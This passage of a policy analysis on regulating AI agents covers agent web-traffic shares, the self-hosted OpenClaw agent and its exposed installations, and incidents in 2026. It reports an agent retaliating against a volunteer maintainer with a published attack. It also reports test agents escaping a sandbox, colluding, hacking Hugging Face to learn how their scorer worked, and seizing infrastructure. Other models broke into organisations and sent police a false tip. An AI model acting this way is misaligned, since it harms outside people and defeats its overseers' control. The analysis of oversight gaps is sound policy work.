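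That advantage matters most for people like the Las Vegas gunman. Checking a customer's identity or criminal record would not stop an attacker with no history of wrongdoing. His requests to the model might reveal his plan, but only if he needs the provider's model to carry out the plan and the provider examines the requests.

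## How concentrated AI agent activity on the web is

The case for regulating only large firms assumes that a few of them account for most agent activity. Nobody keeps a register of agents, so the best evidence comes from companies that protect websites from unwanted software. These companies try to work out whether each visit comes from a person, an agent or a simpler automated program (a bot).

### Which products send the most requests

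HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) counts the agent requests that reach the company's customers each month. A request is a single action, such as loading a page or running a search. In April, four products sent about 95 per cent of these requests. Two were browsers with a built-in agent, Comet from the AI search company Perplexity and Atlas from OpenAI. The other two were the Claude Chrome Extension, which lets Anthropic's model operate Google's browser, and ChatGPT Agent, which browses on OpenAI's computers.

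On 8 September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can fill in forms, book travel and buy things. Muse sent 59 per cent of AI agent requests in October, according to HUMAN Security's latest report, cited in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026).

| Agent | April | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet (Perplexity) | 48.1% | 40.7% | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| Claude Chrome Extension (Anthropic) | 17.3% | 22% | 7% | 3.5% |
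| Atlas (OpenAI, closed in August) | 21.3% | 4.1% | – | – |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 8.6% | 19.8% | 28.5% | 15.9% |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent, when it browses) | – | 7.3% | 11% | 14% |
| Muse (Meta) | – | – | about 40% | 59% |

In each of these months the three largest companies together sent between 89 and 95 per cent of the requests, but they were not the same three companies. Perplexity fell from first place to under 4 per cent in two months. That drop could have happened without most of its users leaving. Total agent traffic grew about eightfold between August and October, while requests from Perplexity's Comet browser fell by about 30 per cent, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*.

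A law that named the leading agents in August would have left out Meta's Muse. A size threshold would have covered Meta. But a threshold as high as the $1 billion in annual research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest might have missed Perplexity, a far smaller company, when it was sending nearly half of the traffic.

The table also ranks suppliers, and the deployers are mostly their customers. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had used Muse within about six weeks. A rule on large deployers would miss nearly all of these people, but a rule on Meta could reach them all. So the 89 per cent that Meta and OpenAI sent in October supports the coverage argument only if lawmakers bind suppliers.

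### Why another company put OpenAI at 96 per cent

BrightEdge (2026), which sells software that helps companies appear in search results, said in June that OpenAI accounted for 96 per cent of "live AI user-agent activity". In HUMAN Security's count for the same month, OpenAI's agents sent about 24 per cent of requests and Comet sent 48 per cent.

The two companies were probably counting different things. When someone asks ChatGPT about hotels in Lisbon, it may fetch a few web pages to write its answer, and those requests are labelled "ChatGPT-User". HUMAN Security classes them as scraping (the automatic copying of pages) and leaves them out of its agent figures. BrightEdge probably includes them. Its press release describes its category only as AI acting on behalf of users, but it mentions "fetching" and claims 88 such requests for every 100 visits from ordinary search results. Agents that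 operate a browser are much too rare to produce that many.

A combined count of scraping and agent requests would consist mostly of scraping, so the operator that fetched the most pages would rank first. PPC Land reports that in December 2025, real-time scrapers made up 24 per cent of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN Security saw, while agents made up 1.7 per cent. That is about 14 scraping requests for each agent request.

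HUMAN Security's category is closer to the usual meaning of an agent, because looking up a page to answer one question is hardly pursuing a goal over many steps. But the boundary is unclear, since ChatGPT might read forty pages for a research task and a Comet user might only ask for a summary of the page already on the screen.

Other companies use the word "agent" more loosely still. DataDome, a competitor of HUMAN Security, includes crawlers, which collect pages in bulk to train models or build search indexes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* that Meta sent half of the traffic on that wider count in the third quarter of 2026. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* uses "agent traffic" for all non-human traffic, which the company puts at more than half of all internet traffic. In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent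 (So Far)*, Packer (2026) counts only AI assistants that operate a real browser and finds that they make up 0.2 per cent of visitors.

### Agents missing from the count

HUMAN Security recognises agents by their behaviour, by the name their software gives, and sometimes through information from website publishers. Even large firms' agents can be hard to spot. Comet's visits look much like a person's, and Meta tells users that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". Fullstory's *Agentic Commerce is Live on Your Site. Can You See It?* explains that Muse can be recognised because its pointer jumps from click to click. Someone who wrote their own agent could make the pointer move smoothly, and a website might then mistake the agent for a person.

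If HUMAN Security recognised only half of all agent requests, and the rest came from other operators, Meta and OpenAI's share in October would have been about 45 per cent instead of 89. The company can't count the requests it doesn't recognise.

Some evidence suggests that the large firms' lead is real. In early 2025 most of the agents that HUMAN Security detected were open-source ones that developers were using or testing, so its methods can detect agents from outside the big companies. Commercial products overtook them later that year, after ChatGPT Agent and Comet came out. Tools for building one's own browsing agent still have a small share of traffic. The largest, Browserbase, quadrupled its traffic in June 2026 but reached only 2.8 per cent of the total, and fell to 2 per cent by August. But these developers had no particular reason to hide, so their numbers are a poor guide to how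 many criminals there are.

The June count also depends on which websites it covers. Shops, media companies and travel firms received 98.6 per cent of the agent requests, and financial services received under half a per cent. An agent inside a hospital's network would not appear in the count.

HUMAN Security sells a product for monitoring and controlling AI agents, and BrightEdge helps brands get noticed by them. Both profit if their customers worry about agents, so both have a reason to emphasise how fast agent traffic is growing. It is less obvious why either would exaggerate one supplier's lead.

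There are few independent checks. The closest comes from DataDome, though it sells products similar to HUMAN Security's. DataDome attributed 33 per cent of September's agentic browser requests to Muse, even though it detected Muse only in the last nine days of the month. This agrees with HUMAN Security's finding that Muse took a large share very quickly.

Packer also sells a detection service, but his main finding, that few visitors are agents, goes against his commercial interest. Among 9.8 million visitors in 30 days, about 1 in 500 was an agent, or about 1 in 300 once he excluded bots. His sample came from a few dozen customers, many of whom probably signed up because they had trouble with bots. He compared his result with a study by Microsoft Clarity, a web analytics service, that found 5.2 million agent sessions across 230,511 sites, or fewer than one a day per site. Microsoft looked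 only for agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so its study doesn't measure agent traffic from anyone else.

### Work that never reaches a public website

Codex's 14 per cent in October covers only the time it spent on the web. A coding agent that edits files on a programmer's computer, or an agent that sorts claims inside an insurance company, exchanges messages with the model's provider but may not visit any websites. Big companies may well run very large numbers of these internal agents, in which case web traffic understates their share of agent activity. Individuals also run coding agents at home, and no public figures compare the two groups.

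Model providers and inference hosts have better records, because every step an agent takes uses tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, reports that Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026. OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each handle more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 650 trillion a month, for customers who connect their own software to a model. These totals do not separate agents from chatbots, translation or other uses, so they show that model access is concentrated but not how much of it agents use.

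### Requests, tokens, agents or harm

The same agent behaviour can produce different figures depending on whether a study counts sessions or requests. In Microsoft's study, a quarter of agent sessions reached a checkout page, while in HUMAN Security's October data, 1.9 per cent of requests did. Both findings can be right, because an agent that looks at 49 pages and then pays makes 2 per cent of its requests at the checkout, but its whole session counts as having reached it.

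The unit used to measure activity matters for the formula given earlier, where c is the share of activity that a rule covers and k is how harmful the remaining activity is per unit, relative to the covered activity. Suppose large firms' agents cause exactly half of all harm. If those firms account for 90 per cent of web requests, each request from everyone else must be nine times as harmful on average, so k is 9. If they account for half of the tokens, k is 1. Anyone who measures c in web requests therefore has to estimate k for requests too, rather than assume it is 1.

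Supporters of the coverage argument need a count of actions that can do damage, such as payments, emails, changes to files and commands run on other people's computers. Web requests are a weak substitute, because 85 per cent of those in October went to product and search pages. We can infer very little from Meta's large share of shopping activity about who supplies the agents that defraud people.

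Their opponents need figures on harm, broken down by who caused it. For a disaster that one person could cause alone, they also need to know how many operators are able to cause it and want to. The number of agents running doesn't measure either of these. About a quarter of Muse's 10 million users use it on a given day, but 2.5 million people booking holidays don't make such a disaster more likely. A break-in might take only a few thousand requests, too few to notice among the requests from those users.

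Tokens are most useful for judging how much a government could achieve by regulating access to models. They cover agents that websites don't recognise, including many that individuals run with OpenClaw, as long as the model runs on a company's computers.

### How websites identify and block agents

The simplest way for a website to identify an agent is to read the name that the software sends with each request. Anyone can send a false name, so a site that checks only the name will admit software that fakes it. TechIntelPro reports that in January and February 2026 DataDome found 16.4 million requests that falsely claimed to come from Meta's main crawler and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to be ChatGPT-User.

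A standard called Web Bot Auth makes impersonation much harder. The agent's supplier creates two linked cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other in a directory on its website. The agent signs each request with the secret key. The site it visits looks up the public key and uses it to check that the signature was made with the secret key. The site, or a security company working for it, can then keep a list of suppliers whose signed requests it will accept.

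Even Meta doesn't use the system consistently. In early November, Meta moved Muse's keys from meta.com to muse.ai, so a site that accepted only the old directory could no longer verify Muse. On 10 November, half of Muse's requests on DataDome's network had no signature, according to Search Engine Journal.

A valid signature shows that a request came from Muse, but not which of Muse's users asked for it or why. A thief can also publish his own keys and sign everything his agent sends, just as spammers authenticate mail from domains they have bought, so the site still has to decide whether to trust him. Signing is most useful after something has gone wrong, because the site knows which supplier to complain to, and a supplier like Meta can look up the user.

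Websites are blocking agents more often. HUMAN Security's customers blocked 8.9 per cent of agent requests in May 2026, 21.3 per cent in June, 17.5 per cent in July and 21.9 per cent in August. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent within two weeks of its launch, according to Slashdot's *Meta's New 'Personal AI Agent' Muse Beats ChatGPT in Downloads* (2026). Other companies welcome agents, and Fullstory describes one brand that encourages them to shop on its site.

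These rates cover only the agents that HUMAN Security recognised, so an agent that passes for a person appears in neither the blocked requests nor the total. A site that turns away every agent it recognises therefore punishes honest operators and gives them a reason to disguise their agents. Signing helps them only where sites treat signed agents better than unknown visitors, for example by admitting agents they would otherwise block as bots.

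Hidden operators lose much less, because nearly all visitors who arrive without a signature are people, and a site can't turn them all away. Packer's figure, which excludes bots, is 1 agent in 300 visitors. At that rate, a shop with 30,000 visitors would have 100 agents among them. A detector that caught 90 per cent of agents and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of people would stop 90 agents and 299 human customers. Few shops would accept a detector when more than three-quarters of the visitors it stopped were customers.

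A shop can avoid some of this cost by letting everyone browse and asking for proof of identity only at risky steps, such as a password change or a large payment. That would hinder an agent that uses stolen cards, but it would do little against one that breaks in through a flaw in the shop's software and never reaches the identity check.

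## OpenClaw: agents that individuals run themselves

Websites can't count agents they don't recognise, many of which run on people's own machines. The best-documented example is OpenClaw, free software that runs a personal agent on a laptop or rented server. Anyone can install it without a company's permission.

### From hobby project to craze

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Xakep, a Russian computer-security magazine, reports that he had AI write it within weeks and did little testing. Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude, so he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw a few days later. Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines, reports in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the number of installations visible from the internet rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than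 a week. In February Steinberger took a job at OpenAI, whose chief executive said that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open source.

The biggest rush came in China. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026) describes nearly 1,000 people gathering outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where engineers were installing the software for free. The queue included a retired aviation engineer and a nine-year-old. Within weeks, five large cloud companies were offering OpenClaw on rented servers with one-click installation. Tencent Cloud alone passed 100,000 OpenClaw users by early March. People who found this too hard could pay a stranger 100 to 500 yuan to set it up remotely.

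Users soon complained. Some told The Wire China that their agents had given company accounts or personal details to strangers, and others had run up large bills by leaving an agent on in the background. A consultant in Shanghai asked Tencent's version to sort his files into two folders, and it permanently deleted dozens of the files. The government barred employees of state-owned companies and government agencies from deploying OpenClaw, and published safety advice for everyone else.

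By September a Chinese technology outlet was calling OpenClaw a "relic of the past". According to *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026), the main reasons were that it was hard to set up and expensive to run. By then the United States had more installations than China. OpenClaw's developers still released another version in October.

### What runs on the user's machine

The user installs a program called the gateway, which connects to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram so that the user can give the agent a job from a phone. The gateway then calls a language model, and the agent can run commands and programs on the user's machine, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). The agent keeps its memory in files on the same machine.

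The model that OpenClaw uses usually runs elsewhere. Xakep reported in May that OpenClaw used Anthropic's Claude Opus by default, but users can choose another company's model or run one on their own hardware. According to Tencent's instructions, the OpenClaw app is free, but users pay for servers and model calls. The cost of calls adds up quickly because a single session can use more than 200,000 tokens and a heavy user can use 50 million in a day.

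OpenClaw users therefore include all three groups of small operators described earlier, from holders of commercial model accounts to people who run everything themselves.

### Why the counts range from 21,000 to 780,000

Nobody has to register an OpenClaw installation. Most published counts come from security companies that scan the internet for gateways accepting outside connections.

The security company Censys made the first large count on 31 January. It searched for web pages with "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" in their titles and found 21,639. Most of them still required an access token, so a visitor without one could see that an agent was there but couldn't give it orders. João Cruz of Bitsight, another security company, reports a slightly higher figure in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, but his count covers nearly two weeks instead of one day.

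SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, reports in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that it found more than 40,000 exposed OpenClaw installations in its first 24 hours of scanning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* counts 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses. SecurityScorecard's public dashboard later showed 135,000, then 220,000, and by May more than 780,000.

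In late March, Etay Maor of Cato Networks, a network-security company, searched Censys's data during an interview relayed by Claw Times. He got almost 500,000 results for OpenClaw, more than double the number he had found a week before. But according to longform.social, Censys checked how the software responded and confirmed only 63,070 live installations on 31 March, within a few days of Maor's search. His search probably also counted machines that only appeared to be running OpenClaw or had already gone offline.

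| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Result | What the count covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Control pages with one of two titles |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Over 30,000 | Installations seen during the period |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Installations at 28,663 addresses |
| Late March | Cato Networks, using Censys | Almost 500,000 | Results of a live search |
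| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 | Installations confirmed by their responses |
| May | SecurityScorecard | Over 780,000 | Installations reachable from the internet |

Another well-known figure, 605,904 installations, comes from a public "watchboard" summarised in fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*. The watchboard placed 345,097 of them in China and 151,562 in the United States. It also advertises a product for securing agents. BestHub's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* explains that each entry records an address and a port. A server that moved to a new address might therefore appear twice.

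None of these figures is a count of users. They can be too high, because people forget servers they have rented and one person can run many agents. But such scans also normally miss laptops behind home routers, and Censys noted that many owners reportedly reach their agents through private tunnels that its scans can't detect.

The number of hidden installations depends partly on OpenClaw's default settings, and the sources disagree about what those were. Censys writes that the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on unless the owner changes this. Xakep blames the high counts of visible installations on a default that opened the gateway to the whole internet, but later in the same article it describes the default as local-only. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies AI agents, agrees with Censys and attributes the exposure to misconfigured installations, cloud servers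 and owners' own choices. If that is right, the visible installations are mostly exceptions to the default, and the hidden ones could easily outnumber them.

Tencent's figure is the most useful one here because it counts customers. It puts 100,000 OpenClaw users on just one of five Chinese clouds in early March. With people on laptops and outside China included, the total that spring was probably at least a few hundred thousand and could have been over a million. Meta's Muse had more than 10 million users within about six weeks.

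### Whose models they use

OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to models from many companies and bills the user through a single account. On 23 November 2026, its *OpenClaw* page showed a total of 14 trillion tokens and 498 models. The ten most used models had handled about 11.9 trillion tokens that month.

| Developer | Models in the top ten | Tokens that month |
|---|---|---|
| StepFun (China) | 1 | 6.72 trillion |
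| DeepSeek (China) | 4 | 2.65 trillion |
| MiniMax (China) | 2 | 1.33 trillion |
| Z.ai (China) | 2 | 0.90 trillion |
| Nvidia (United States) | 1 | 0.30 trillion |

OpenRouter does not mark which of these models are open-weight. DeepSeek and Z.ai have released many open-weight models, but StepFun's Step 5 Preview, which handled more than half of the tokens, may be available only from StepFun. That would make StepFun a chokepoint for the model's users, but StepFun is in China, where American and European regulators have little power. OpenRouter could monitor requests to any of these models.

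The list leaves out many users, including those who connect OpenClaw directly to a Claude or ChatGPT subscription and Chinese users who buy model access from the cloud company that rents them the server. So the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic from the top ten doesn't mean that OpenClaw users have stopped using their models.

The tokens also give a rough check on the number of users. At 50 million tokens a day each, about 8,000 people could have used 11.9 trillion in a month. At one million a day each, it would take about 400,000 people. The actual number among OpenRouter's customers is probably in between, since a few heavy users can account for most of the tokens.

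China's National Data Administration reported that the country's AI use rose from 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 to 140 trillion a few months later. OpenClaw's top ten models on OpenRouter handled about 0.4 trillion a day, equal to 0.3 per cent of the later figure. This percentage doesn't measure OpenClaw's share of Chinese AI use, because OpenRouter's customers can be anywhere, many Chinese users don't go through it, and the official total includes chatbots and every other use of a model. The OpenRouter and official figures were also recorded months apart.

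A better comparison may be with the roughly 650 trillion tokens a month that OpenAI alone processes for customers who connect their own software. OpenClaw's top ten on OpenRouter come to less than 2 per cent of that. This suggests that the self-hosted activity visible on OpenRouter is small compared with what the largest providers process, which helps the coverage argument. However, not all of OpenAI's total comes from agents.

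### What happened when Anthropic raised the price

In early 2026 a $20 Claude subscription could power an OpenClaw agent that would have cost hundreds of dollars at Anthropic's ordinary rates, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*. On 4 April Anthropic began charging subscribers for every token they used through OpenClaw, on top of their subscription. The Next Web (2026) reported that costs rose by up to 50 times for some users.

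Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that capacity was limited. Steinberger, who by then worked for a competitor, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's features and then locking out open source. The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* quotes both. The change shows what small operators can do when a large provider makes access harder, although neither man presented it as a safety measure.

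Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models, had already published instructions for them. *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), dated 27 March, offered users who had been "cut off" two alternatives. They could use a hosted model such as Z.ai's GLM-5 by creating an access token and pasting it into OpenClaw's settings, or download a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, and run it on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. Users who didn't want to type the commands could ask their agent to switch models for them.

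Only running the model locally would hide the agent's work from every provider. Hugging Face recommended hosting for people who wanted the best models, so operators who avoided providers still had to accept a weaker agent.

Many users did not need to try either. OpenAI still let subscribers use OpenClaw, and one of its employees publicly encouraged this on the day of Anthropic's announcement, according to Virtual Uncle, a technology blog. Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai also sold subscriptions that worked with OpenClaw. A user who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI left one large American company for another, so the move did not reduce the coverage of a rule that binds both.

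Anthropic soon revised its restriction. On 21 April, ClawdBytes' *Anthropic says OpenClaw-style Claude CLI usage is allowed again* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff had told the OpenClaw project it could use Claude through Anthropic's command-line program. In May, Anthropic planned to give subscribers a separate, capped monthly credit for such tools. It paused that plan on 15 June, and Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that third-party apps still draw on the ordinary subscription limits. In July, however, a different agent program still warned a blogger that he would pay by the token (Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026)).

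There seems to be no public count of how many people switched models. The Chinese models' dominance on OpenRouter in November is weak evidence of a mass move, because it began before the restriction. On 24 February, more than five weeks earlier, Chinese models handled 61 per cent of the tokens used by OpenRouter's ten most popular models. That figure covers all OpenRouter customers, not only those with OpenClaw, so comparing it with November's list can't show how much the restriction added to Chinese models' use. Low prices alone could explain much of the trend.

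Some activity has moved the other way, from self-run agents to large providers. Every, a small company, had been running dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented servers, and its engineers spent much of their time restarting crashed agents and renewing expired logins. In October it replaced the agents with one that runs on Anthropic's infrastructure, according to ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026). Convenience therefore brings some agents within reach of rules on large firms without any rule requiring the move, at least among businesses with legitimate work.

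The April episode is limited evidence about d, the displacement in the earlier formula, because Anthropic raised the price for everybody, which gave people on tight budgets the most reason to leave. If it had instead closed the accounts of people whose agents were attacking others, far fewer people would have been looking for a new model, but they would have been far more dangerous, and the Hugging Face instructions would have worked just as well for them.

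### The attack on a volunteer maintainer

In February 2026 a volunteer reviewer for a software project rejected a contribution from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then wrote and published an article attacking him. Gardhouse and Oueslati write that it did so "independently", but they don't name the agent's operator or say whether anyone traced them.

Liability depends heavily on the operator's role. If the operator told the agent to retaliate, this was ordinary harassment with a new tool. If the agent chose to retaliate, the operator is at fault for leaving it unsupervised with the means to publish. Neither a reader of the article nor the volunteer can tell which happened. The records that could settle it are the operator's instructions, which OpenClaw keeps on the operator's machine, and the requests sent to the model's provider, if the provider kept them.

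The harm was small compared with a catastrophe, but it fell on a private person who had no contract with anyone involved. A rule on large deployers would have helped him only if the agent's operator were one. He would have needed a company that could identify the operator, or at least stop the agent.

### Which companies could reach the operators

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) examines how companies could make agents easier to trace and supervise. It uses "deployer" to mean the company that serves a model or agent to users, such as Anthropic, not the person who puts the agent to work. Such a company already sees the model's inputs and outputs. It could attach an identifier to the agent's actions, watch for misuse as it happens, and keep logs for later investigations. If an unidentified person's agent ran a scam, a regulator could use the identifier to find the company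 and ask it to investigate the user or shut the agent down.

These measures would work almost as well for an OpenClaw user with a Claude account as for a customer of Anthropic's own products. They wouldn't give Anthropic a full view, because it would see only what the gateway sends. Chan and colleagues point out that a user can build an agent from several companies' systems, none of which alone looks significant enough to justify intervening. OpenClaw makes this easier because its users can switch models by changing a setting.

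In 2024 Chan and colleagues expected model companies to observe a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. OpenRouter's list suggests that many OpenClaw users will use less capable models if they are cheap.

For people who avoid those companies, Chan and colleagues look first to suppliers of computing power, which could notice a very large deployment, ask whether it consists of agents, and require proof that the customer has suitable controls. But an OpenClaw gateway that calls an outside model needs only a small server, which looks like any other small server. This approach is therefore better suited to finding someone who runs thousands of agents or hosts a large model than someone who runs three agents.

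A cloud company could still help protect its small customers' agents from hijacking. SecurityScorecard found that 35.4 per cent of the installations it could see had a flaw that would let a stranger run commands on them. Its vice-president for threat intelligence, Jeremy Turner, expected criminals to assemble hijacked agents into a botnet, as spammers had done with infected home computers. OpenClaw has no central off switch and no way to update every installation at once, so each owner has to fix the flaw alone. But at least 30 per cent of the installations that Censys found were on Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba could block outside connections to the gateway's usual port unless a customer asked for them, as internet providers did with port 25 to curb spam. That would protect careless owners from hijackers but would not stop owners who mean harm.

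ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for add-ons, is another place where one organisation can protect many users it can't identify. Xakep reports that the security company Koi examined all 2,857 add-ons then available and found that 341 were malicious. Many of these stole passwords and cryptocurrency. Steinberger first said that checking so many submissions was impossible and that users were responsible for their own safety. Under pressure, the project then arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check every upload and rescan active add-ons daily. The developers admit that cleverly hidden instructions could still get through.

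Chan and colleagues' other approach is to work through the services that agents use. A bank could refuse agents that carry no identifier from a trusted company, and a code-sharing site could do the same for automated contributors. If the site that received the rejected contribution had done this, the volunteer would at least have had somewhere to send a complaint. But an agent can avoid the check by using the site as a person would, and if the site asks for proof of identity, the operator may supply a forged or stolen document. Chan and colleagues expect many honest users to accept identifiers anyway, because the official connections for software are easier to use. The operator of the agent that attacked the volunteer might have been one of those users, if they had simply left it unattended.

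China has discussed a more direct version. The Wire China reports that Chinese regulators could introduce identity numbers for agents so officials can trace each one to its owner. Chinese cloud companies and app makers could enforce this requirement for most of their customers, but like Senator Warner's bill, it would probably miss people who run their agents entirely at home.

These measures would burden people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that because a few computing companies serve most of the market, monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If useful services accepted only certified agents, people would also have to accept whatever terms the certified companies set. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting strict requirements to dangerous tools, such as laboratory platforms that handle pathogens, and having an independent body issue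 free identifiers to people who run their own agents. A bookkeeper with an OpenClaw agent could then identify it to her clients' banks without handing her correspondence to a large AI company.

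## The 2026 breaches by agents of the largest AI firms

A rule on large firms is little help when an agent attacks a stranger and its owner stays hidden, as may have happened to the volunteer. But a far bigger attack in July 2026 came from agents that OpenAI was running on its own computers. Few companies are easier for a regulator to find, so the case is a good test of the assumption that small operators pose the gravest risk.

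### The break-in at Hugging Face

Before OpenAI releases a model, it tests how well the model can break into computer systems. In one of these tests, ExploitGym, agents try to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switches off the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing this, to measure the most they can do. It runs the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut them off from the internet and from each other.

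On 8 July OpenAI began a round of ExploitGym tests with tens of thousands of agents. Three outside researchers later examined what went wrong: Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another through a service that supplied them with software packages. By 13 July these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

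Many of the agents had received a task that was impossible by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help the others.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day in August. It describes how the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private data. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also stored files in an account belonging to a customer of a second company, and took over another organisation's application running on a cloud service. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents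 had altered any public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that few of its staff used. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could buy, played a smaller part, and the version in the test lacked the usual safeguards. No one could have identified this risk from a ranking of agents by users or web requests, because the research model had hardly any users.

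### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an intrusion by an autonomous agent and reported it to law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

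On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity on its systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these after the break-in. On 20 July the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

The firm could have stopped the agents much earlier. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package service to communicate, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service, and responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, fixed the flaws they knew about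 and let the tests resume on 7 July, but by 9 July an agent had found another way out.

OpenAI's report says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the agents' message board or see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed the warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI let the tests go on even though it had security staff, monitoring tools and a complete view of its own agents. This counts against the view, which follows from Shavell's analysis, that rich firms will take care because they have a lot to lose. Having a lot to lose makes a firm careful only if the people who see a warning understand what the firm could lose by ignoring it.

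### More incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Other companies checked their own records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, some of which dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The logs had existed for months before anyone read them.

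CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites and one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

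In another case, outside researchers reported that agents had made thousands of edits to DSEWiki, a German programming wiki, and used it to coordinate with one another. The case has an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. The agents were apparently OpenAI's, though the entry describes this as reported rather than established.

Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other firms. Most had no known effect in the real world, unlike the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, incidents on this scale at several firms make it hard to dismiss that attack as one company's freak accident.

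### Rules that begin when a product is released

OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of these agents. But the main duties on deployers would not have applied, because testing a model's hacking ability is neither a high-risk use under the EU AI Act nor the kind of decision Colorado's law covers.

Laws on developers come closer to applying, but they mostly concern models that companies release. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) studied how three laws and a federal bill treat internal deployment, the use of an AI system only inside the organisation that developed it. Their analysis describes the legal position in January 2026, six months before the break-in.

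| Law or bill | What it requires for internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose models | Covers systems that a provider puts into service for its "own use"; signatories to the code report serious incidents at any stage | Detailed reports on a model are due only when it goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use every quarter; incident reports within 15 days | No definition of "extensive" internal use and no independent check |
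| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of large developers | The same gaps, and it applies only to models with a link to New York |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill | Developers hand over code, training data and model weights on request | The ban on non-compliant deployment applies only to systems that leave the developer's custody |

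The bill has the clearest gap. A company could run a powerful system internally for years, and the government would have no reason to ask about it. Officials would need to know which company to ask before they could request the records, and they would have few clues about a system with no outside users. New York's register would list the large developers but not the systems they run in-house.

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its assessment of catastrophic risks before it uses a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that the statute doesn't specify whether extensive use depends on the number of users, the volume of work or something else. OpenAI's research model was hardly in use if measured by the few employees who had access to it, but its volume of use was enormous because they could run it in a test with tens of thousands of agents.

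SB 53's requirement to report incidents may not have applied either. The law defines a critical safety incident mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic harm, and the break-in caused none of these.

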